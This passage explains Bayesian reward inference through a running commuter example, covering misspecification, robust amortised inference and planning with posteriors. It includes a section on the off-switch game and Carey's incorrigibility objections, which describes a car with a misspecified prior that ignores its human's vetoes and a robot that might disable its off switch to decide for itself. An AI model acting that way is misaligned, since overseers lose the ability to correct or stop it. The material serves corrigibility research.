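The second term grows in proportion to n unless the two values fit equally badly. The posterior therefore concentrates on the value whose distribution is closest to g, even if that distribution is far from g. Sun, Nicholls and Lee (2026), in *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation*, warn that such a value may have no meaning outside the model.

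For example, suppose the observer is wrong about how rational Alice is. The coast road is closed, and the observer sees which of the other two roads she takes each day. Alice chooses by softmax with β = 2, and her pleasure in the forest, F, is 0.5. The log odds that she takes the forest road are β(F − 1) = −1, so she takes it on 27% of days. An observer who assumes the wrong β can still match this frequency with a different value of F.

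| Assumed β | Estimate of F | Standard deviation after 100 days | Standard deviation after 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 2 (correct) | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The observer who overestimates Alice's rationality gets the narrowest posterior. After 1,000 days, this observer's estimate is 14 standard deviations from the true value.

A wrong summary function can be just as damaging. Suppose Alice likes neither kind of scenery, and the recorded time runs until she reaches her desk, 10 minutes after she parks. The observer thinks it stops when she parks. Alice takes the direct road, and her records are 30 minutes with probability 0.9 and 40 minutes with probability 0.1. The observer's model gives exactly these probabilities for someone who likes the forest or the sea. Five 30-minute records reduce the observer's probability that Alice likes neither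 to 0.000006, and a single 40-minute record rules it out. Since the wrong model fits perfectly, no analysis of the durations could reveal the mistake. The observer could discover it by timing one trip on a known route.

Deistler and colleagues call a simulator misspecified if no parameter values make its output resemble the data. That definition covers many serious errors, but it doesn't cover either of these examples, because in both the simulator reproduces the data with the wrong rewards.

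### People who are still learning

Most models of the agent also assume a fixed policy. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) studies what happens if the agent is still learning while the observer watches.

The main experiment used a 5 × 5 grid with a hole and two reward cells. Each reward was a whole number from 0 to 4, giving 25 possible combinations, each with a prior probability of 4%. The learning agent started with all its Q-values at zero, chose actions by softmax, and updated its Q-values after every episode using the rewards it had just received.

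To model such an agent, the observer keeps a separate imaginary learner for each of the 25 combinations. After each observed path, she works out what rewards each learner would have received under its combination and updates its Q-values. She then uses the updated policy to compute the likelihood of the next path, which therefore depends on the paths before it.

Giles and Chan ran 150 simulations for each combination of agent and assumption. When the observer treated a learning agent as fixed, or a fixed agent as learning, the average probability she gave the true rewards after 181 paths was barely above the 4% she had started with. This average could come from posteriors that stayed flat or from posteriors that settled on wrong rewards. The second seems more likely after so many paths, since even small errors in the likelihood accumulate.

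The early paths misled the observer most. As the learner approached its final policy, the assumption of a fixed policy became more accurate. Giles and Chan see this as a reason to let people practise before data collection begins.

The observer didn't need to know exactly how the agent learned. In one set of tests, a parameter λ between 0 and 1 set how much the agent relied on the rewards that followed an action rather than on its own earlier estimates. When the true λ was 0.5, the observer gave the true rewards a probability of at least 20% for any λ it assumed from 0 to 0.8. Only the most extreme mismatches were about as harmful as assuming that the agent didn't learn at all.

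An agent's behaviour can even be more informative while the agent is still learning. Suppose an agent chooses between two buttons that each produce an apple or a banana at random. If it knows this, it has no reason to prefer either button, so an observer can't infer its tastes from its choices. An agent that is still learning and gets an apple from one button will tend to press that button again only if it likes apples. In another test, Giles and Chan constructed four reward functions that shaping makes indistinguishable for a fixed agent. With β = 5, the posterior from a learner's behaviour converged on the correct one. Discarding the practice phase can therefore waste evidence if the observer can model it.

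In every experiment, the agents were simulated, and the observer saw their full paths and knew β. The experiments show that ignoring learning can ruin the inference, but they don't show whether these simple learning rules describe people well enough to correct it.

### Records unlike the training data

An amortised network has an additional problem when the simulator is wrong. If the simulator never produces a particular record, the training loss doesn't constrain the network's output for that record, so the output depends on the network's design and random starting weights. For example, no value of θ can produce a 50-minute commute for Alice. Bayes' rule would give zero divided by zero, which would alert the observer, but a network would return an ordinary-looking posterior. Dax and colleagues point out that methods that compute the likelihood can be more robust here, as long as the record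 is improbable under the model rather than impossible.

Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx (2024), in *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models*, measured how outliers affect the estimates of neural networks. They first estimated the mean of a normal distribution, a problem with an exact solution. Adding a value of −100 to 20 ordinary observations lowers the exact estimate by about 4.5, and the network's estimate fell by the same amount. The network reproduced the sensitivity of the model itself, which assumes that such values almost never occur.

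The next test used the drift diffusion model, which describes quick choices between two options. Noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two boundaries, and the person responds. The parameters include the rate of accumulation, the distance between the boundaries, and the non-decision time, which covers seeing the stimulus and moving the hand. One stray response among 200 distorted the estimates. A very short one reduced the estimated non-decision time and increased the estimated distance between the boundaries. With several very short responses, the average estimate of the non-decision time became negative, which is impossible. An exact posterior could not have produced this estimate, so the error came from the network.

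To make the network more robust, Wu and colleagues replaced 10% of the simulated responses in the training data with random ones. The random response times came from a distribution with very heavy tails, and the two choices were equally likely. The new network gave sensible estimates until about 25% of the responses in one experimental condition were extreme. But on clean data, its estimates were 12% to 24% less accurate, depending on the parameter, and its posteriors were wider.

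The stray values used in training mattered. A network trained with times spread evenly from 0 to 20 seconds coped best with long stray responses, including some beyond 20 seconds, but broke down earlier with short ones. In the bell-curve example, two networks trained with lighter tails became more sensitive again when the stray values were extreme. How a network will extrapolate is hard to predict from its training data alone.

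Wu and colleagues also analysed real data from three people who judged the brightness of images. Each person completed about 4,000 trials under instructions to be fast and about 4,000 under instructions to be accurate. For two of the participants, the standard network's estimates in the fast condition changed noticeably when they removed responses shorter than 200 milliseconds or longer than 2.5 seconds. The robust network's estimates were similar either way. Only the robust network's estimates showed the smaller distance between the boundaries that is expected when people are told to be fast.

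In reward inference, this training would help when Alice occasionally stops to run an errand on her commute. It would help little if the model has the wrong β or leaves out the learning process, because those errors affect every record.

### Checking predictions against real data

A posterior predictive check uses the real records directly. The observer draws values of θ from the posterior. For each value, she runs the planner and simulates a dataset of the same size as the real one. She then compares some feature of the simulated datasets with the same feature of the real data.

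Suppose 40 of Alice's 200 commutes took 40 minutes and the rest took 30. In each of the three cases where she likes some scenery, the model predicts about 20 of the longer commutes, with a standard deviation of 4.2. In the fourth case, a 40-minute commute is impossible. Since no value of θ predicts a count near 40, the simulator must be wrong, perhaps about the traffic. The cause is usually less clear, because a check can also fail when the inference picked poor values of θ and better ones existed. If the method has passed its calibration tests, the simulator is more likely to be at fault.

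Passing a check proves less than failing one, especially if the observer checks the same features she used for the fit. The menu model matched people's search times but got their eye movements wrong. Both observers who assumed the wrong β would pass a check on how often Alice takes the forest road, because they chose F to match that frequency.

A change in the environment can distinguish the two assumptions about β. Suppose a toll lowers the value of the direct road from −2 to −3, and Alice now takes the forest road on 73% of days. The observer who assumed β = 1 predicts 50%, and the one who assumed β = 4 predicts 95%.

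### Tempered and scoring-rule posteriors

If the observer suspects that the simulator is wrong but can't fix it, she can give the data less weight. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power α:

P_α(θ | D) ∝ P(θ) P(D | θ)^α

At α = 1 this is the usual posterior, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the prior. With α = 0.5, the observer counts 200 records as if they were 100, which throws away half her evidence if the model is correct.

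Tempering widens the posterior but doesn't move the best-fitting value. After 1,000 days, the observer who assumed β = 4 would have to set α = 0.02, counting those days as 20, to bring the true F within two standard deviations of her estimate. She can't know this without knowing the true F. For any fixed α, enough data will again make her certain of the wrong value.

Computing a tempered posterior used to require a new MCMC run for every dataset and every α. Sun and colleagues train one network that takes both as inputs. One version of their method reuses ordinary simulated pairs and weights each by r(x, θ)^(α − 1), where r comes from a ratio network. For α below 1, this gives more weight to pairs in which θ fits the record poorly. On four standard problems, the network's posteriors were about as accurate as those from MCMC. An observer can then vary α and immediately see which conclusions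 still hold.

A scoring-rule posterior replaces the log-likelihood with a different measure of fit, one that she can estimate from simulations. A common choice is the energy score:

S(θ, x) = 2 E|X − x| − E|X − X′|

P_S(θ | D) ∝ P(θ) exp(−w Σᵢ S(θ, xᵢ))

X and X′ are two independent records simulated with θ, and w sets the weight of the data. The first term measures how far simulated records are from the real one. The second lowers the score when simulated records are spread out, so that a simulator can't improve its score by always predicting the middle. For the commuter whose trips take 20 or 40 minutes with equal probability, a simulator that reproduces this pattern has an average score of 10, while one that always predicts 30 minutes scores 20, which is worse. The energy score therefore ranks the two simulators correctly, unlike squared error.

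The table gives the probability that Alice likes neither kind of scenery after a single commute.

| Recorded duration | Usual posterior | Tempered, α = 0.5 | Energy score, w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 30 minutes | 0.036 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 50 minutes | undefined | undefined | 0.04 |

Tempering doesn't help when the model assigns a record zero probability, because zero to any positive power is still zero. The energy score gives a sensible result for a 50-minute trip, but it leaves the observer uncertain after a 20-minute trip, when she should be certain. She also has to choose w, and the right value depends on whether she measures time in minutes or hours.

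Sinha Roy, Everitt and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Bayesian deep reinforcement learning*, use a scoring-rule posterior to learn how an environment responds to an agent's actions, updating the posterior after every episode. They chose it because their neural simulators have no usable likelihood and ABC scales poorly to many parameters. They infer the environment's dynamics and the rewards the agent receives, not the goals behind someone else's behaviour. If the method were used to infer such goals, it could simulate many trips from each planner run, each of which takes little compute, as synthetic likelihood can.

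If the observer assumes β = 4, both alternatives would still give the wrong estimate, F = 0.75, because the model reproduces Alice's choices exactly when F = 0.75. The observer would do better to treat β as unknown and record Alice's choices with and without the toll. The log odds of the forest road give β(F − 1) = −1 without the toll and βF = 1 with it. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives β = 2, so F = 0.5.

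## When the whole posterior changes the decision

Suppose a self-driving car now takes Alice to work, and its only data about her tastes is the record of one 30-minute commute. Its posterior assigns probability 0.036 to her liking neither kind of scenery and 0.321 to each of the other three cases. The car could plan using all four probabilities, or it could replace them with a single estimate of her tastes and plan for that.

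### Why the posterior mean is often enough

The case for a single estimate is strong. If the rewards are linear in θ, a policy π has an expected total reward of θ · μ(π), where μ(π) stands for its feature expectations. Suppose the car chooses its policy once and learns nothing more about θ. Then μ(π) is the same whichever θ is true, so averaging over the posterior gives

E[θ · μ(π)] = E[θ] · μ(π)

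The right side is the value of the policy to someone whose reward parameters equal the posterior mean. The best policy for that person therefore has the highest expected reward under the whole posterior, and knowing the rest of the posterior can't lead to a better one. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) call this result well known in *The Off-Switch Game*. It also holds when each state-action pair has its own unknown reward, because a table of rewards is linear in its entries.

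For Alice, the posterior mean is 1.29 for both F and S. The forest road is then worth −3 + 1.29 = −1.71, the coast road is worth the same, and the direct road is worth −2. Averaging over the four cases gives the same numbers, so the car loses nothing by planning with the mean.

The proof doesn't cover planning with the posterior's peak. Suppose the robot that has to get past a lawn has a posterior probability of 60% that grass doesn't matter. If it plans for this more probable case, it goes straight across, with an expected reward of 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (−10) = −4.6. If it plans with the mean, it cuts the corner, with an expected reward of −3.2.

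### Risk and nonlinear rewards

The theorem applies only to expected reward. The forest road is worth −1 to Alice with probability 0.64 and −3 with probability 0.36, while the direct road is always worth −2. The forest road has the better mean, −1.71, but a car that must avoid the −3 should take the direct road. Because the mean doesn't show this spread, the robots in the lava experiments planned for the worst of several posterior samples.

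The theorem also requires the rewards to be linear in θ. Suppose Alice's pleasure in the forest were F², with F equally likely to be 0 or 2, and the direct road were worth −1.5. At the mean, F = 1, the forest road is worth −3 + 1 = −2, so the car would take the direct road. But F² averages 2, so the forest road is worth −3 + 2 = −1 on average and is the better choice. The car avoids this error if it averages the rewards instead of the parameters. It then plans with E[R(s, a; θ)] for every state and action, which still takes only one planner run.

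That remedy fails if θ also affects how the world responds to the car's actions. For instance, another driver's destination determines where that driver will steer. A single reward function then cannot replace the posterior, because each θ has its own transition probabilities.

### When the environment changes

An estimate can lead to good decisions on one map and bad ones on another. Suppose the car breaks the tie between the three most probable cases by assuming that Alice likes only the forest. While all the roads are open, it takes the forest road, which is as good as any. When the forest road closes, the estimate makes the coast road worth −3, so the car takes the direct road at −2, even though the coast road's expected value under the posterior is still −1.71.

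Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar problem in which a person shows a robot how to place a vase at the centre of a table. The person may want the vase at the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a cup. All three goals explain the demonstration, so a robot that settles on one of them will do well with the table as demonstrated but can fail when the layout changes.

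The posterior mean still gives the right decision after the road closure because the proof holds for any transition probabilities. It can fail, though, if the new environment lets someone who knows θ make a choice later on. Suppose the city opens a road that is worth −3.5 before counting scenery and leads to a fork, where Alice takes over the driving and chooses between forest and sea. The road is worth −3.5 + max(F, S) to her. At the posterior mean, she likes both kinds of scenery equally and gains nothing from the choice, so the road is worth −2.21, worse than every other road. But there is a 96% chance that she likes at least one kind, so the road's expected value is −3.5 + 0.964 × 2 = −1.57, better than every other road.

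### What a question is worth

The car could also ask Alice about her tastes before it sets off. If it knew them exactly, it would take the direct road when she likes neither kind of scenery and a road she enjoys otherwise. Its expected reward would be 0.036 × (−2) + 0.964 × (−1) = −1.04. Without asking, the best it can expect is −1.71. The difference, 0.68, is the expected value of perfect information:

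E[max_π θ · μ(π)] − max_π E[θ] · μ(π)

The value of learning θ before planning is never negative, because planning separately for each θ can't do worse than using one plan for all of them. If a planner puts all its probability on one estimate, the two approaches have equal value and every question appears worthless. A planner with only the posterior mean would therefore choose the right road today but would never give up any reward to learn more.

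A question's value depends on the decision its answer can change. The table compares four questions that Alice could answer truthfully before a single trip.

| Question | Information gained | Expected reward after the answer | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which scenery do you like, if any? | 1.75 bits | −1.04 | 0.68 |
| Do you like the forest? | 0.94 bits | −1.07 | 0.64 |
| Do you like both? | 0.91 bits | −1.68 | 0.04 |
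| Do you like either? | 0.22 bits | −1.68 | 0.04 |

Asking Alice about the forest provides nearly the same amount of information as asking whether she likes both the forest and the coast, but the forest question is worth 18 times as much. If she says she doesn't like the forest, the car takes the coast road, which she has a 90% probability of enjoying. If she says she doesn't like both, her answer doesn't determine which scenic road to take. A scenic road is then worth −2.05, so the car takes the direct road.

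Recording more commute times would be a poor substitute for asking Alice. They can show only whether she likes any scenery, so even an unlimited number of them is worth just 0.04 for the next trip.

Acting can also provide information. Suppose the car has no record, so each of the four cases has probability 1/4 and every road has an expected value of −2. It has to drive Alice on two days, and she will comment on the scenery after the first. If it tries the forest road, she likes it with probability 1/2, and the second trip is then worth −1. Otherwise the second trip is worth −2. The expected total over the two days is −3.5, compared with −4 if the car takes the direct road twice. If the car planned only once, using the mean, it would rate the two plans equally.

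### The off switch

A machine can also leave the final decision to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this option in a game with a robot and a human. The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. Acting is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The robot doesn't know U, but the human does. If the robot waits, the human lets it go ahead with probability h(U) and otherwise presses the off switch. The robot tries to maximise the human's reward, so its incentive to wait is

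Δ = E[h(U) U] − max{E[U], 0}

A rational human lets the robot act exactly when U is positive. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)], and the incentive becomes

Δ = min{E[max(U, 0)], E[max(−U, 0)]}

This can't be negative, and it is positive if the robot believes that U could be positive or negative. The human's decision reveals the sign of U, so the robot accepts being switched off for the same reason that the car asks Alice a question.

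Suppose the car proposes the forest road, and Alice can veto it in favour of the direct road. Relative to the direct road, U is +1 if she likes the forest and −1 if she doesn't. Taking the forest road without consulting her has an expected value of 0.29, and waiting for her decision has an expected value of 0.64. A car certain that she liked the forest would gain nothing by waiting.

The robot also has to treat the human's decision as evidence. If it modelled the off switch as a random event with a fixed probability, waiting would be worth a fraction of E[U], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. The robot could at best be indifferent between waiting and the better of those two options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result with earlier work on the shutdown problem by Soares and others.

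People also make mistakes. In the softmax model of choice, the human lets the robot act with probability

h(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU))

where a larger β again means more reliable choices. (The paper uses β for the reciprocal.) If Alice makes the right choice with probability p, waiting is worth p − 0.36. That beats acting only if p is above 0.64, which is the chance that the car's own guess is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so it shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

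For a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, they derive an exact formula:

Δ = s² E[h′(U)] − |m| P(override)

The first term is the robot's uncertainty multiplied by how strongly the human's permission depends on U. The second term is the loss that overrides, meaning human decisions that go against the robot's best guess, would cause if they were unrelated to U. The formula is derived by using the identity E[U h(U)] = m E[h(U)] + s² E[h′(U)], which holds when U is normally distributed, and then subtracting max{m, 0}.

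With a rational human and m = 1, the incentive is 0.40 if s is 2, 0.083 if s is 1, and 0.004 if s is 0.5. An overconfident posterior can therefore lead the robot to the wrong decision. Suppose the correct s is 1 but the robot infers 0.5. If the penalty for waiting is 0.01, the robot will act without asking, although asking would have been worth eight times that penalty.

Adding artificial uncertainty can make a robot less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that gets a noisy reading of each customer's preference. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but, after a point, reduced its usefulness, which fell faster when the robot had more actions to choose from.

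### Objections to deference through uncertainty

The argument assumes that the robot's model allows that it could be wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs scenarios in which an error in the parameterised reward function removes the incentive to follow shutdown commands. For example, suppose the programmer of Alice's car assumed that everyone likes the forest, so the prior gives no probability to F = 0. The car is then certain that U = 1 and interprets every veto as a mistake. If it expects her to make mistakes 5% of the time, waiting is worth 0.95 and acting is worth 1, so it ignores her. It would do so even if she hated the forest, and no number of vetoes would change its belief.

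*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 restatement of the game, distinguishes between the distribution from which Nature draws the true utility and the robot's subjective belief about that utility. The robot's incentive to wait depends on its belief, so it matches the human's benefit, which depends on the true utility, on average only if the belief is accurate.

Carey argues for systems that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly, instead of relying on an entire prior and reward model. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a reward-uncertain agent behaves acceptably when asked to shut down, but its sufficient conditions are demanding. They include that the agent can control whether it shuts down, that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown, and that the agent knows what the human has observed.

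Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human in their model is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot could learn about U in other ways, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself.

How serious these objections are depends on what we want from a machine with an off switch. In the version of the shutdown problem that *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) attributes to Thornley, the agent must shut down whenever someone presses the button. Uncertainty about rewards can't guarantee that, because the robot complies only when it calculates that complying is better. The 2026 paper instead ties the requirement to particular circumstances, since different behaviour may be desirable in different ones, and this version fits the example of the toddler in the car better.

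### Two drivers at an intersection

The off-switch game is a theoretical model, but simulated driving provides evidence of how much the whole posterior helps in a working planner. Liu, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-Encoding Bayesian Inverse Games*, study a robot car that meets a human driver at an intersection. The driver will either turn left across the robot's path or go straight, and θ is the position of the driver's goal.

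Each driver wants to reach a goal with little effort and without coming too close to the other, so each one's best path depends on the other's. A game solver replaces the planner and looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of paths in which neither driver can do better by changing only their own. The problem is an inverse game because the robot sees part of the human's path and must infer the θ that led to it.

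The posterior mean works poorly here because it may lie between the two likely goals, where no driver is heading. The proof that justifies using the mean also doesn't apply, since θ affects how the human responds to the robot.

To infer the posterior, Liu and colleagues train a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compresses data into a few random numbers and reconstructs it. Theirs has a game solver built in:

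1. The encoder takes the last 15 observed positions and orientations, y, and outputs the mean and covariance of a bell curve q(z | y) over 16 hidden numbers, z.
2. The decoder turns a sample of z into a goal position, θ = d(z).
3. The solver computes the equilibrium paths T(θ) for that goal.
4. Training compares these paths with the observed ones and adjusts both networks.

Training maximises

E[log P(y | T(d(z)))] − KL(q(z | y) ‖ N(0, I))

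The first term, averaged over samples from q(z | y), rewards goals that explain the observed paths. The second keeps the distribution of the hidden variables z close to a standard normal. Since the solver accepts only goal positions, the decoder has to express θ in that form, which people can interpret, even though the training data doesn't include the drivers' real goals. The decoder also learns the prior, so decoding samples from the standard normal gives a typical range of goals before the robot has observed anything.

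The networks learn from gradients, which have to pass through the solver. At an equilibrium, the paths v satisfy a set of equations G(v, θ) = 0. If θ changes slightly, v must change so that the equations still hold:

(∂G/∂v)(dv/dθ) = −∂G/∂θ

The program solves these linear equations for dv/dθ, so it doesn't have to differentiate every step of the solver. Training on 560 simulated encounters took 14 hours. After that, the networks could draw 1,000 samples from the posterior in about 7 milliseconds without solving any games.

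Liu and colleagues compared five ways of using this information. One planner grouped the posterior samples into two clusters and minimised the expected cost over both. Another planned for the posterior's peak. Two used maximum likelihood, which looks for the goal that best explains the observed path and ignores the prior. One of these started its search at random and the other at a goal drawn from the learned prior. The last drew a goal from the prior and never updated it.

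The table shows how often the cars came too close when the human turned left. The threshold was the smallest distance in any trial where the robot knew the human's goal, so these "collisions" need not involve contact.

| Planner | Human crosses first | Robot crosses first |
|---|---|---|
| Full posterior | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| Posterior peak | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| Maximum likelihood, random start | 17.05% | 7.59% |
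| Maximum likelihood, start from prior | 16.28% | 6.03% |
| Fixed sample from prior | 17.83% | 7.59% |

Most of the improvement comes from combining the prior with the observations, which a single estimate can do. When the human crossed first, planning with the posterior's peak was nearly as safe as planning with the full posterior. The percentages are consistent with 129 trials per planner in this setting and 580 in the other. If those totals are right, the full posterior had one fewer collision than the peak in the first setting and eight fewer in the second (5 against 13). These counts favour the full posterior but don't establish how much safer it is.

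Maximum likelihood did badly because, while a driver is still approaching the intersection, many goals explain the path about equally well, and the search returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. In one run, it returned going straight as the human's goal, and the robot committed to crossing. By the time the human turned, it was too late to avoid a collision.

Planning with the full posterior gave the robot lower costs than planning for the peak only when the robot crossed first. In that case, if the two cars arrived almost together, planning for the peak sometimes led both to accelerate and then both to brake, which didn't happen with the full posterior. When the human crossed first, both planners had consistently low costs, with those of the full posterior slightly higher. When the human went straight, it was easy to stay safe, and planning for the peak had the lowest cost. The full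 posterior made the robot unnecessarily cautious in several trials.

*Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces these results and also gives the encoder features from a camera image of the other car. In the first new experiment, blue cars always turned left and red cars always went straight, so the colour worked like a turn signal. The robot planned with the full posterior both with and without images. When the human turned left and crossed first, the collision rate was 0% with images and 1.57% without them. When the robot crossed first, the rate was 0% in both cases.

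In the second experiment, colour gave no information about where a vehicle would go, but trucks could only go straight. Seeing that a vehicle was a car raised the probability of a left turn only from 40% to 50%. The collision rate for left-turning cars was 0.58% with images and 1.73% without, which would be one collision and three collisions if there were 173 trials in each condition. The images had a clearer effect on comfort. When a truck approached, the robot with images drove on, while the robot without them steered away until the truck had passed.

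These experiments also show that planning with a correct posterior doesn't make up for late information. In one run, the robot without images hedged between the two goals, recognised the left turn too late, and had to brake hard.

All the human drivers were simulated. They played the game that the robot's solver assumed, and their goals came from the same distribution as the training data. With real drivers, both the learned prior and the assumption that drivers play an equilibrium could be wrong.

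### Asking for the right demonstrations

The robot at the intersection has to wait for information, but a learner that can request demonstrations can choose what to ask for. Brown and colleagues use the posterior to find the states where the robot's current plan is most likely to go badly wrong. They sample reward functions from the posterior and compute the best plan for the most probable one. For each state, they then calculate this plan's loss under each sampled reward function, relative to the best plan for that function. The robot asks for help in the state where the 95th percentile of this loss is highest, and stops asking when the percentile is below a chosen threshold in every state.

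This rule chooses a plan from a point estimate but needs the whole posterior to evaluate that plan. The plan has zero loss in every state under the reward function at the posterior's peak, so a robot that had only this estimate would stop before asking its first question.

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also start from the result that the posterior mean maximises expected reward. They argue that this may not be enough where mistakes are dangerous, and instead require a policy that is "probably approximately correct" (PAC):

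P(regret < ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Regret is again the reward lost relative to the best policy. For Alice's trip, we set ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1. The forest road has zero regret with probability 0.64 and a regret of at least 1 otherwise. No road meets the standard, so the car has to learn more. If Alice then answers that she doesn't like the forest, the coast road has zero regret with probability 0.9, which just meets the standard.

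In the general method, an expert with a known β demonstrates the task from a starting state that the learner chooses. For each state and each alternative action, the learner classifies its policy as correct, approximately correct or wrong, depending on how much better the alternative would be. The policy's action counts as wrong if it is worse by at least ε(1 − γ). Smaller losses at every step add up to at most ε, because the discounted weights 1 + γ + γ² + … sum to 1/(1 − γ). The learner then picks the starting state whose demonstration it expects to reveal the most about these classifications.

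This differs from asking about whatever is most uncertain. Bajgar and colleagues give an example with two states. In the first, one action is worth 5 or 7 with equal probability and the other is worth 1. In the second, each action is independently worth 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 otherwise. An older rule, which measures uncertainty about the expert's action probabilities, scores the first state at 1.0 and the second at 0.86, so the expert would be asked about the first. But the best action in that state is already known, while knowing the rewards in the second state would increase the expected value from 2.9 to 2.99.

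Bajgar and colleagues prove that their rule eventually produces a PAC policy. While no policy meets the standard, some state offers an expected information gain of at least

δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² / (4|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S|)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The initial uncertainty is finite, so dividing it by this minimum gain gives an upper bound on the expected number of queries. The bound is extremely loose. With 100 states, four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it comes to about 1.5 trillion queries.

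The experiments needed far fewer queries. On a 10 × 10 grid where episodes could start in only two places, a version of the rule that gave more weight to frequently visited states reached zero regret and met the PAC standard with ε = δ = 0.1 by query 50. The unweighted version performed about as well as Brown and colleagues' method and a rule that seeks information about the rewards in general, so the advantage came from concentrating on states the learner would visit.

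On an 8 × 8 grid where episodes could start anywhere, the advantage largely disappeared. Learning about the rewards and learning about regret gave similar results, and Brown and colleagues' method roughly matched both.

A third grid had a "jail" that the agent could never leave. An earlier method selected the states where it predicted the expert's actions would be most random and requested demonstrations there. Every action in jail is equally useless, so the expert acts at random there no matter how many demonstrations the learner has seen. The earlier method selected the jail every time and gained no useful information, while both new rules found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs.
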